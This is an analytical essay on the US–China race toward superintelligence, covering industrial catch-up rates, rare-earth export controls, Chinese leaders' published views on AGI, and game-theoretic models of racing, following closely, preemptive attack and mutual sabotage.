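Binder's figure is a maximum for an economy that puts growth first, and a real economy would fall short of it. A Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate is that AI will add only about 1 percent to US output over a decade. Binder fairly objects that this estimate assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. But his calculation leaves out trade. The United States buys many of its machines and components abroad, and if it could no longer do so, it would have to build the missing industries before its factories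 could copy themselves.

### How long the United States would need to catch up

Suppose China's industrial base is K times as large as America's, and that the American base doubles every d₁ years and the Chinese base every d₂ years. After t years the American base has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/d₁, and China's by a factor of 2 to the power t/d₂. The two are equal after

t = log₂(K) / (1/d₁ − 1/d₂).

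If China's industrial base is twice as large as the American one, but the American base doubles every year while China's doubles every two years, the United States catches up in two years. Over that time, the American base grows from 1 unit to 4 and China's grows from 2 to 4.

This assumes that China never learns to grow as fast. If China trails in AI by nine months, it may begin the same process nine months later. In that time, an American industrial base that doubles every year grows from 1 to 1.68, while China still has 2. If China then uses its older models in all its factories and also doubles every year, it stays 19 percent ahead of the US.

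The table applies both calculations to the ratios given earlier. The last column shows the head start that would just offset China's larger base if both countries doubled their output every year after starting.

| China's base relative to the American one | Time to catch up if China doubles every 2 years | Time to catch up if China doubles every 18 months | Head start needed if both double every year |
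|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (manufacturing) | 16 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 2 (example above) | 2 years | 3 years | 12 months |
| 2.3 (electricity) | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| 9.2 (new robots) | 6.4 years | 9.6 years | 38 months |

A nine-month lead would be just long enough for the US to overtake China if manufacturing value added is the right measure, but too short if electricity is. The robot ratio probably overstates China's advantage, because it counts only one year's purchases of one kind of machine. But it may be the most relevant measure in the early years if robots turn out to be the scarcest part of an automated economy.

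The value of a nine-month lead also depends on how fast industry is growing. While electricity generation still takes four years to double, nine months of growth adds only 14 percent. If factories eventually double every three months, nine months of growth multiplies them by eight, and China's base, 2.3 times as large, would not make up for that. China's industrial size therefore protects it most at the beginning, and less and less if growth speeds up.

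China's older models might also run its factories less well. Suppose China started nine months late with twice the industry, and its output doubled every 15 months while US output doubled every 12. China would lose its advantage two years after the United States began. China would also need enough chips to run the models. Binder finds that robots and chips are such a small part of an automated economy's costs that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not change the growth rate much. A country could therefore pay much more for chips and still grow almost as fast, but this doesn't help if it can't get them.

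More output does not always mean more power, either. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, presumably because an ordinary economy takes about that long to double. This comparison holds only if the economy grows through better technology. China makes far more goods than the United States today but is not decades ahead of it, and an American army with much better weapons might need fewer of them.

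### Can good advice replace experience?

Whether the United States could industrialize as fast as these examples assume depends on why it manufactures less than China now. If the main reasons are expensive labor and a shortage of people who know how to run factories, AI would help with both. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Labor costs in an American factory full of such robots would be little higher than in a Chinese one. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects rapid AI progress, also argues that a superintelligent AI could quickly build a robot economy.

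American industry has grown this fast before. It built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. But it did this partly by converting car factories and retraining industrial workers, and China now has more of both than the US.

Binder also argues that a few jobs that are hard to automate would not stop the process. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. That is true on average, but the remaining task might be one that a former accountant would need time to learn, such as aligning the tools in a magnet factory.

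Making rare earth magnets is a good test of how much intelligence alone can do. Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate because they are chemically similar. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, by the International Energy Agency, lists knowledge that companies outside China lack, including chemical data on separation and practical experience of making industrial-grade magnets. An AI could probably work out some of this from theory and choose good experiments for the rest, but it would still need a plant to run them in. Few companies outside China supply the special furnaces and presses, and customers can wait several years for them.

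Permits cause further delay, and a country that takes two years to approve its first power lines loses more time than a nine-month lead gave it. A government that believed it was in a race could waive its own rules, and Binder points out that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring one. He concludes in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that output could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation, but his calculation starts after AI has arrived.

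Advice also spreads more easily than factories do. If China copied a cheap American robot, its manufacturers might be able to mass-produce it sooner than American manufacturers could.

Superintelligence would probably end shortages of expertise within months and shortages of equipment within years. The American lead could therefore be decisive if it lasted for years, but if it lasted less than a year, the United States would still be ordering machines for most of that time.

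### Putting AI to work

A country that takes nine months longer to put AI into its factories loses as much time as one whose models are nine months behind. China's robot purchases don't show whether it would put AI into factories faster than the US. Most industrial robots so far have been unable to see or plan, and engineers had to program every movement in advance. Buying many of them shows that a country can automate, but is weak evidence of how much AI it uses.

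The United States has more robots per factory worker than China, according to The Robot Report. China has 166 for every 10,000 workers, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. It has the most robots in total because its workforce is so large, but much of its manufacturing still relies on manual labor. China therefore has more to gain from automation, but also more work to do before AI could run its factories by itself.

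China is catching up quickly. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's metal and machinery industry, which makes equipment for other industries, installed 44 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024. Chinese companies supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in the country, but foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, so China still needs them. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029, which is steady but far slower than an industrial explosion.

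China's electricity supply also suits automation. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that electricity provides 30 percent of the energy used by Chinese homes, vehicles and factories, compared with about 22 percent worldwide. The government wants to raise China's share to 35 percent by 2030. Data centers use only about 2 percent of the world's electricity, so for now China's supply matters more for running machines than for training models.

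Politics may slow AI adoption in China more than technology does. Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. A company that has to keep paying a worker has less reason to pay for AI as well. American employers can usually dismiss people more freely, so AI may spread faster through American offices. But Beijing's plans for AI put more weight on industry, and its state-owned banks and companies could finance and install robots that private investors would consider too risky. An American advantage in office work would help the United States earn money and do research, but would do little to help it build drones.

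### Rare earths

China also makes things that American factories need, so it could slow an American build-out. Rare earth magnets, for example, go into missiles and the motors of robots, electric cars and drones. In 2024 China produced 60 percent of the ore for these magnets, 91 percent of the refined metals and 94 percent of the finished magnets, according to the IEA. In 2005 it made about half of the magnets.

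Beijing used this position in April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed plants for a time. In October 2025 Beijing announced licences for five more rare earths and even for foreign products that contain Chinese raw materials. It suspended those rules after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

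The April 2025 rules still apply. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In June 2026 China also restricted exports to ten American companies after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies. Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the move as largely symbolic for magnet exports but predicts that it will raise those projects' costs and delay them.

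The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $1.5 trillion in the United States. This estimate includes the full value of products that contain rare earths. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, but a manufacturer can't sell a car without the motors that contain them. The actual loss would depend on how strictly China enforced the rules and how quickly companies found substitutes.

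China's hold on rare earths is already weakening. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that the top supplier's share of refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and projects 70 percent by 2035 if new plants open on time. Magnets will take longer, because the magnet plants planned outside China could use only a third of the ore that mines outside China are expected to produce. Meeting all the demand outside China would cost about $60 billion over a decade, less than a tenth of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and companies instead cut the country's demand by 30 percent from that year's level.

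The timing favors Beijing if superintelligence arrives soon. An American lead of nine months would run out long before new magnet factories could replace Chinese ones, and the United States would need the most magnets just as it was trying to build its first tens of millions of robots. If China cut off magnet exports, American companies could still train better models, and Washington could retaliate by withholding chips or chipmaking tools. Washington could also prepare by stockpiling. The IEA puts the net cost of running a stockpile that covers a year of imports for all countries outside China at only about $200 million, but governments would have to fill it while China was still selling.

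## How Chinese leaders see AI

How China responds to an American lead depends on how much its leaders think the lead matters. If they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, they can accept being a few months behind and concentrate on using it well. If they believe the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, even a short lag will frighten them, and they may race, bargain or attack. Outsiders have to infer which view the leaders hold from what they publish and what the government does.

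### From the 2017 plan to the Washington summit

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the New Generation AI Development Plan, which committed the government to making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* notes that the plan's research topics already included mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence".

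The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI in October 2018. At these sessions an expert lectures, Xi Jinping gives a speech, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. Xi called AI a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition and asked scientists for breakthroughs in basic theory. His speech committed the state to more basic research and to control over core technologies, but not to any particular kind of AI.

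The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, but its April 2025 session was the first on AI in six and a half years. DeepSeek had just surprised the world with its R1 model. Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and told officials to "face disparities head-on", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He ordered work on advanced chips and basic software, more computing infrastructure, and AI lessons at every level of education. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Two analysts from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, note in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that this was the first time China's leadership had called the risks of AI "unprecedented".

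That August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy for using AI in science, industry, consumer products and government. The policy sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The best-known are for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

On January 20, 2026, Xi told ministers at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). But he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told officials to adapt AI to local conditions, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). Earlier construction had left data centers with a lot of idle computing power.

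The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, came out in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan commits the government to buying computing services, pooling the capacity of scattered data centers and looking into very large clusters. On AGI, it only encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention AGI.

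In July 2026 Xi gave his longest public speech on AI, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). His firmest promises were to developing countries. China would offer them 5,000 training places over five years and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Ng and Chan 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

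Xi used similar language at the White House that September. He told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that people must stay in control of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and that the White House announced the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Asked about the term, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), so the American announcement is no evidence that Xi thinks superintelligence is coming.

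### Is AGI the goal?

Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries. In his testimony, published by Brookings, he describes China as racing simultaneously to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them and to put them into machines. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, makes the same case based on the April 2025 study session. It also quotes a report that some delegates to China's annual legislative meetings supported a crash program to build AGI in 2023, but that by 2024 most thought AGI was a distant goal with little bearing on the economy.

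American Affairs suggests that China's emphasis on adoption may be sincere, though one could suspect that China lacks the chips to do anything else. If it is sincere, Beijing sees AI as a race with no finish line. In this view, an American company may reach some level of ability first, but Chinese factories will have a similar model some months later, and the country that uses it best will gain the most.

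The Jamestown Foundation rejects this account, arguing that adoption and frontier research are parts of one strategy and that AGI has moved from a distant research topic to an explicit goal. Much of its evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI with subsidies for winning projects. Shanghai started its own program in April 2025.

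*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) calls AGI a "national goal" and describes an unusual attempt to reach it. State-backed institutes in Wuhan are putting AI into the city's factories and services so that it can learn from the physical world, as a child does, instead of only from text. A second project, the "large-scale social simulator", models how residents behave and is meant to help officials govern them. Its designers want to build the Party's values into the AI from the start. If they are right about how AI develops, spreading it through the economy would also help make it more intelligent, so China could pursue adoption and AGI together.

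The official texts give each side less support than it claims:

| Text | What it contains on general AI |
|---|---|
| Development plan, 2017 | Research on mathematical models of general AI |
| Politburo session, 2018 | No use of the term, though Xi asked for "disruptive" breakthroughs |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | No use of the term |
| AI+ policy, August 2025 | Foundation models and agents for science, industry and government |
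| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "Exploration" of ways to reach it |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | No use of the term, but references to "thinking machines" and "loss of control" |

Translation adds to the confusion. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that rivals a person's. Translators also differ over a phrase Xi used when he addressed the Politburo in April 2025. In one English version he wants China to "win superiority" in AI, which sounds much more like a bid for dominance than "win the advantage", the wording in Jamestown's translation.

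Jamestown and Hannas and colleagues show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and fund research on it, but not that Xi believes the first country to get it will be able to dictate to everyone else. A government can want AGI for the same reason it wants better batteries. Beijing's reaction to an American lead would depend more on whether its leaders believe AGI gives a decisive advantage than on whether they want it, and none of these texts expresses that belief.

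### Spending, chips and jobs

If Chinese leaders privately expected a race to superintelligence, they would probably spend as if there were one. The Wuhan project is small by that standard. In September 2024 the computing center that hosts its main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops, which equals about 400 of Nvidia's H200 chips if its operators measure speed in the usual way. American rules now let a data center supply up to about twice that many to a Chinese company without a licence. American companies are installing chips by the hundreds of thousands. The Wuhan researchers would answer that their method needs less data and computing power, but they have not yet produced a model that rivals DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

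China has a new $138 billion national fund to guide venture capital, and AI for robots is one of its main targets. Even if all of that money went to AI, it would equal about a fifth of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Beijing does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its purpose is to make chips without foreign help. According to DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when officials compare bids, and some data centers that use Chinese chips get up to half off their electricity.

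China's chip program fits both readings, since the country needs chips for AGI and for everything else. Beijing's response to the H200 is more revealing. When Washington began to allow sales in January 2026, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have wanted every H200 it could get, because Huawei could not replace them in time. Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping customers for Huawei and avoiding reliance on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

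This is good evidence about when Chinese leaders expected AI to matter most, but weaker evidence about what they want. A government that expected a race to be decided in the late 2030s might also give up foreign chips now to build its own industry sooner. Nvidia's later sales of licensed chips also show that officials left at least some companies free to buy.

The court rulings against replacing workers with AI count against the view that Beijing wants AI everywhere as fast as possible, and even more against the view that it is in an all-out race. Officials chose to publicise the rulings, which suggests they put social stability ahead of both rapid adoption and racing.

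Military purchases are weaker evidence of a race. Chan told Congress that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and the supercomputing center in Wuhan does work for national defense. But any modern army would buy software that finds targets or sorts intelligence reports, whatever its government thought about superintelligence. A secret military project to build the most capable general model in the world would be much stronger evidence, but nobody outside China has shown that one exists.

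The government has also tried to keep its experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials evidently think these people know things worth protecting. Yet Chinese companies kept publishing their methods and giving away their models, and in Shanghai Xi again encouraged open source. The government would probably not allow this if it were convinced that one secret algorithm could decide its fate. This may change, since Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that such limits could come from worries about safety or about leaking know-how.

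### "The backward get beaten"

Chinese leaders have a historical reason to fear falling behind in technology. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), a small British force with steam-powered gunboats defeated an empire of about 400 million people. China had to pay Britain, open ports to trade and give up Hong Kong. More defeats followed, and in 1860 British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing. The Communist Party calls the years from the First Opium War to its own victory in 1949 the century of humiliation, and Chinese schools teach it.

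People often sum up the lesson in the saying *luohou jiu yao aida*, "the backward get beaten". Stalin made a similar argument in 1931 to justify the speed of Soviet industrialization. Xi has used the Chinese phrase, adding in a 2015 speech that the poor go hungry and those without a voice get scolded.

In January 2026 Xi compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which Chinese audiences see as the revolution China missed. In Shanghai he compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He was talking about poor countries, but the phrase would remind many Chinese listeners of China's own past.

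A Chinese cybersecurity veteran drew the comparison more directly after reading Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview. He wrote that his side was "still sharpening swords in the age of cold steel" while the other had just brought out a Gatling gun. *China is terrified of Anthropic's Mythos* (Clark, 2026) presents his essay in an English translation by Claude. This is one man's view in a machine translation, but it shows how easily a specialist can see AI in terms of nineteenth-century history.

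The history does not clearly support a race for superintelligence. Britain had been industrializing for more than half a century when it attacked China, and its advantage lay in its factories, finances and navy as much as in any single invention. A reader of that history might conclude that China should spread AI through its whole economy, which is the aim of the AI+ policy. China also tried to overcome its weakness by buying foreign weapons. By the 1890s it had a large fleet that included battleships from Germany, but it still lost to Japan in the war of 1894 and 1895. Officials who have that war in mind have a reason to distrust imported H200 chips, even if refusing them delays China somewhat.

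The saying makes it harder for a Chinese leader to accept permanent second place. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, an experienced observer, wrote after the April 2025 session that the leadership likely sees falling behind in AI as an "existential threat". He also thought Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over them. He inferred this from Xi's call for self-reliance and from American policy, and Xi has not said it in public.

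### Mythos Preview and the new American rules

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese researchers follow the company's work closely. They reacted within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The government's reaction became public in August. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises accounts from unnamed people who said officials in Beijing worried about what Mythos and other American models could do in a cyberattack. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that the officials asked why Anthropic would not let China use Mythos for normal purposes. The officials had no immediate plans to act against American AI companies but were preparing countermeasures in case they needed them.

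This is the closest thing to evidence that Chinese officials fear a particular American model. But the sources are anonymous, and they spoke shortly before Xi's trip to Washington, when Beijing had a reason to let the Americans know it was worried. They also described a fear of hacking, a much narrower danger than an American superintelligence that could disarm China.

Some Chinese developers were more relaxed. Tang Jie of Zhipu told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If he is right, Beijing will soon have to decide whether to let a Chinese company release such a model. That decision will show more about how officials see the danger than their complaints about an American model.

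In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). When the Commerce Department restricted the renting of American chips abroad in November, the ministry accused it of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked for talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that a truce in the trade war was due to expire in January, so the dispute also put both sides' wider trade at risk.

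Xi was milder. On November 19, the day the rental rule took effect, he met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The ministry complained about trade, supply chains and broken agreements, much as it does when Washington restricts other goods. Neither Xi nor the ministry claimed that the rule would help the United States build superintelligence first.

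#### Have views shifted?

Chinese leaders now talk about AI safety more than they used to. Arcesati believes the Shanghai speech was the first time Xi publicly mentioned losing control of AI, though he had warned about losing control of new technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, if they raised it at all. She thinks they took the risks of the most advanced models less seriously when Chinese companies were far from building any.

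Chinese leaders may not mean what Western researchers mean by loss of control. The day before Xi spoke, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that, in Arcesati's reading, used "human control" broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. Lu cannot tell whether the change is sincere or an attempt to win over foreign governments. New Chinese rules for testing models before release would be better evidence of sincerity than more speeches. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects such rules soon.

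Chinese leaders have not made a similar shift on superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan gives AI far more attention than its predecessor did, and tougher American controls have made self-reliance more urgent. But official texts from 2026 still treat AI mainly as a technology to develop and use safely, with AGI as one line of research.

### What the Party believes in private

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi thinks about superintelligence. Xinhua's summaries of Politburo sessions leave out most of what people said, and their purpose is to tell lower-ranking officials what to do. Foreign leaders were in the audience for Xi's Shanghai speech. Even honest officials have reasons to repeat Xi's phrases.

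Omissions from official statements are especially hard to interpret. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noticed that the April 2025 summary didn't mention large language models, agents or AGI. The expert who lectured that day specialized in computer vision, an older branch of the field. Toner suggests that the Politburo may not have been very interested in these newer developments, but says it may just not have wanted to stress them in public. A government that feared losing a race would also have good reason not to say so, because that would show the US how much its lead mattered.

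Rinehart recounts a question that Harry Krejsa, an audience member, put to a panel in Washington in 2025. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what American AI companies were predicting, he would find their lead "nearly intolerable", and he asked why it had not done more damage to relations between the two countries. Xi may have thought the companies were exaggerating, or expected Chinese ones to catch up in time. He may also have been worried and hidden it. His public actions up to then fit any of these explanations. The H200 decision makes hidden worry less likely, at least for early 2026, but Mythos Preview came out after that.

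Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the Chinese Communist Party's leaders, argues that the Party would see a very powerful AI as a threat to its rule, even if a Chinese company built it. The Party has kept power by preventing anyone else in China from organising independently. It has cells inside private companies, commands the army directly, and in 2020 and 2021 curbed the power of the country's largest internet companies. An AI that could outthink officials and act on its own would be a more serious rival than any of those companies, and even an obedient one would give enormous power to whoever was allowed to give it orders.

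Xi's constant demand that AI be "controllable" fits this argument, although he also uses the word for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Costigan disagreed with the general idea in 2025. She thought policymakers tacitly favored AGI as long as it helped the economy and had basic safety mechanisms, and would more likely try to govern it than suppress it. The Wuhan researchers' plan to build in the Party's values suggests at least some people in the system think AGI can be made loyal.

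If Shih is right, the Party might hold back Chinese companies just as American ones were speeding up, and China would fall further behind than its chip shortage alone would leave it. But fear of an American superintelligence would give the Party a reason to let its companies move faster. Party leaders would then have to choose between an AI they might not be able to control and one that Washington controls, and they would have good reason to prefer that nobody built either.

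## What China could do other than trail

Even if trailing would harm China a great deal, racing could harm it more. China could try harder to reach superintelligence first, or it could stay a few months behind without trying to win. It could threaten or sabotage American projects. It could also bargain with Washington over limits that bind both countries. The best course depends on China's chance of winning, how much danger each course adds, and how bad a safe American victory would be for China.

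### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster.

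A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Here e measures how much the team minds a rival's victory. If e is 0, the team is indifferent to who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of care that suits it best, given what the others are doing.

The teams' skills lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is

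1 − μ / (en),

where n is the number of teams. The chance falls to zero once μ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. The race is safer when μ is large, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains a team less. If μ is 1 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Knowing more can make the teams less safe. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams, with μ set to 1.

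| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if e is 1 | Chance of disaster if e is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins. Its care equals its lead in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is how much teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.3, its care is 0.3 if e is 1 but 0.6 if e is 0.5. The leader only has to cut enough corners that the runner-up won't take the even bigger risks needed to overtake it. A runner-up that minds losing less gives up sooner, so the leader can be more careful.

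This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large American lead would leave room for safety. But in the model, teams can't attack each other, sign agreements or copy the winner, and coming second is equally bad whether the gap is a month or five years.

### When racing pays

A simpler version shows what China would gain by racing. If China doesn't race, the United States wins, and the outcome is safe 80 percent of the time. If China races, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, but both sides hurry, and the chance of a safe outcome falls to 60 percent whoever wins. China's expected results are

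not racing: 0.8 × (1 − e)

racing: 0.6 × [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − e)]

Racing is better only if e is more than 0.625. At that value, China would be indifferent between a safe American victory and a gamble with a 37.5 percent chance of a safe Chinese victory and a 62.5 percent chance of disaster. If disaster means human extinction, few people would accept that gamble. The Party might come closer to accepting it than most Chinese citizens, because it could lose power even if an American superintelligence brought those citizens new medicines.

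The compute gap makes racing less attractive for China. The next table shows the value of e above which racing is worthwhile, assuming that each country's chance of winning is proportional to its compute. This assumption is crude and may overstate China's chance.

| US compute relative to China's | China's chance of winning | If racing cuts safety from 80% to 75% | From 80% to 60% | From 80% to 40% |
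|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 7 to 1 | 12.5% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 17 to 1 | 5.6% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The argument for China racing is strongest if doing so would hardly affect safety. American companies already race each other, so Beijing might reason that one more competitor would make little difference. But a Chinese crash program would give Washington a reason to drop whatever safety rules it had. Rendall and colleagues also fear that American talk of a race could push China into one it has not yet joined.

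### Following closely

China could instead try to stay only a few months behind. This would reduce the harm of coming second, because the leader would have little time to build satellites and interceptors. China could also learn from the leader's accidents. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that lasting advantage comes from how widely a country's industries use AI, not from a lead on benchmarks. If that is right, China would lose little by following closely, as long as it is good at using AI.

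Following closely also has a cost, because a leader with a rival just behind it has less room for caution. Take a fearful Chinese government with an e of 0.8. Trailing far behind is worth 0.16 to it, and racing with a 20 percent chance of winning is worth 0.22. If following closely lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 80 to 70 percent but also lowers e to 0.5, it is worth 0.35, more than either. (These figures, and the ones that build on them below, are only for illustration.)

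Trailing is roughly what China does now, but it depends partly on the United States. American chips and answers from American models have helped Chinese companies keep up, and the US government is trying to cut off both. A hidden breakthrough could also leave China much further behind than it realises. If AI research speeds up greatly, even a lag of a few months could become dangerous.

### Why a country that is falling behind might attack

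In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They argue that if superintelligence would let its first owner disarm everyone else, a rival has good reason to stop the project by force. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. If the American lead were large, China would no longer have that last reason to hold back.

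China would have to attack before the US finished building superintelligence, because afterwards it could no longer resist. Katzke and Futerman think Beijing might hope to keep the attack limited, using cyber or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories. The commitment problem makes attacking more tempting, because no American promise about what would happen later could fully reassure China.

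A growing American lead could make attacking the best choice for the government with an e of 0.8. Suppose an attack has an even chance of bringing the two countries level, and otherwise starts a nuclear war as bad as an AI disaster. In a level race, each country has a 50 percent chance of winning and the outcome is safe 60 percent of the time. That race is worth 0.36 to China, so the attack is worth half that, or 0.18. Following closely is worth more, and so is racing with a 20 percent chance of winning. But if American controls make it impossible to follow closely and cut China's chance of winning to 5 percent, racing is worth only 0.14 and trailing 0.16, which leaves attacking as the best of the three.

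The result is fragile, because trailing would be better if the attack had less than a 44 percent chance of success. Still, it shows how a policy meant to make the United States safer could endanger both countries by taking away China's peaceful options.

Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear program, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

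Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China might also hold back from attacking. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that an attack would work. It is also hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as training software. But the researchers think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

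### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, secretly or by force. Since every country would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and a rival would threaten everyone whether it succeeded or lost control of its AI.

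For China, the attraction is that it would not need to match American AI. It would only need to be able to damage it.

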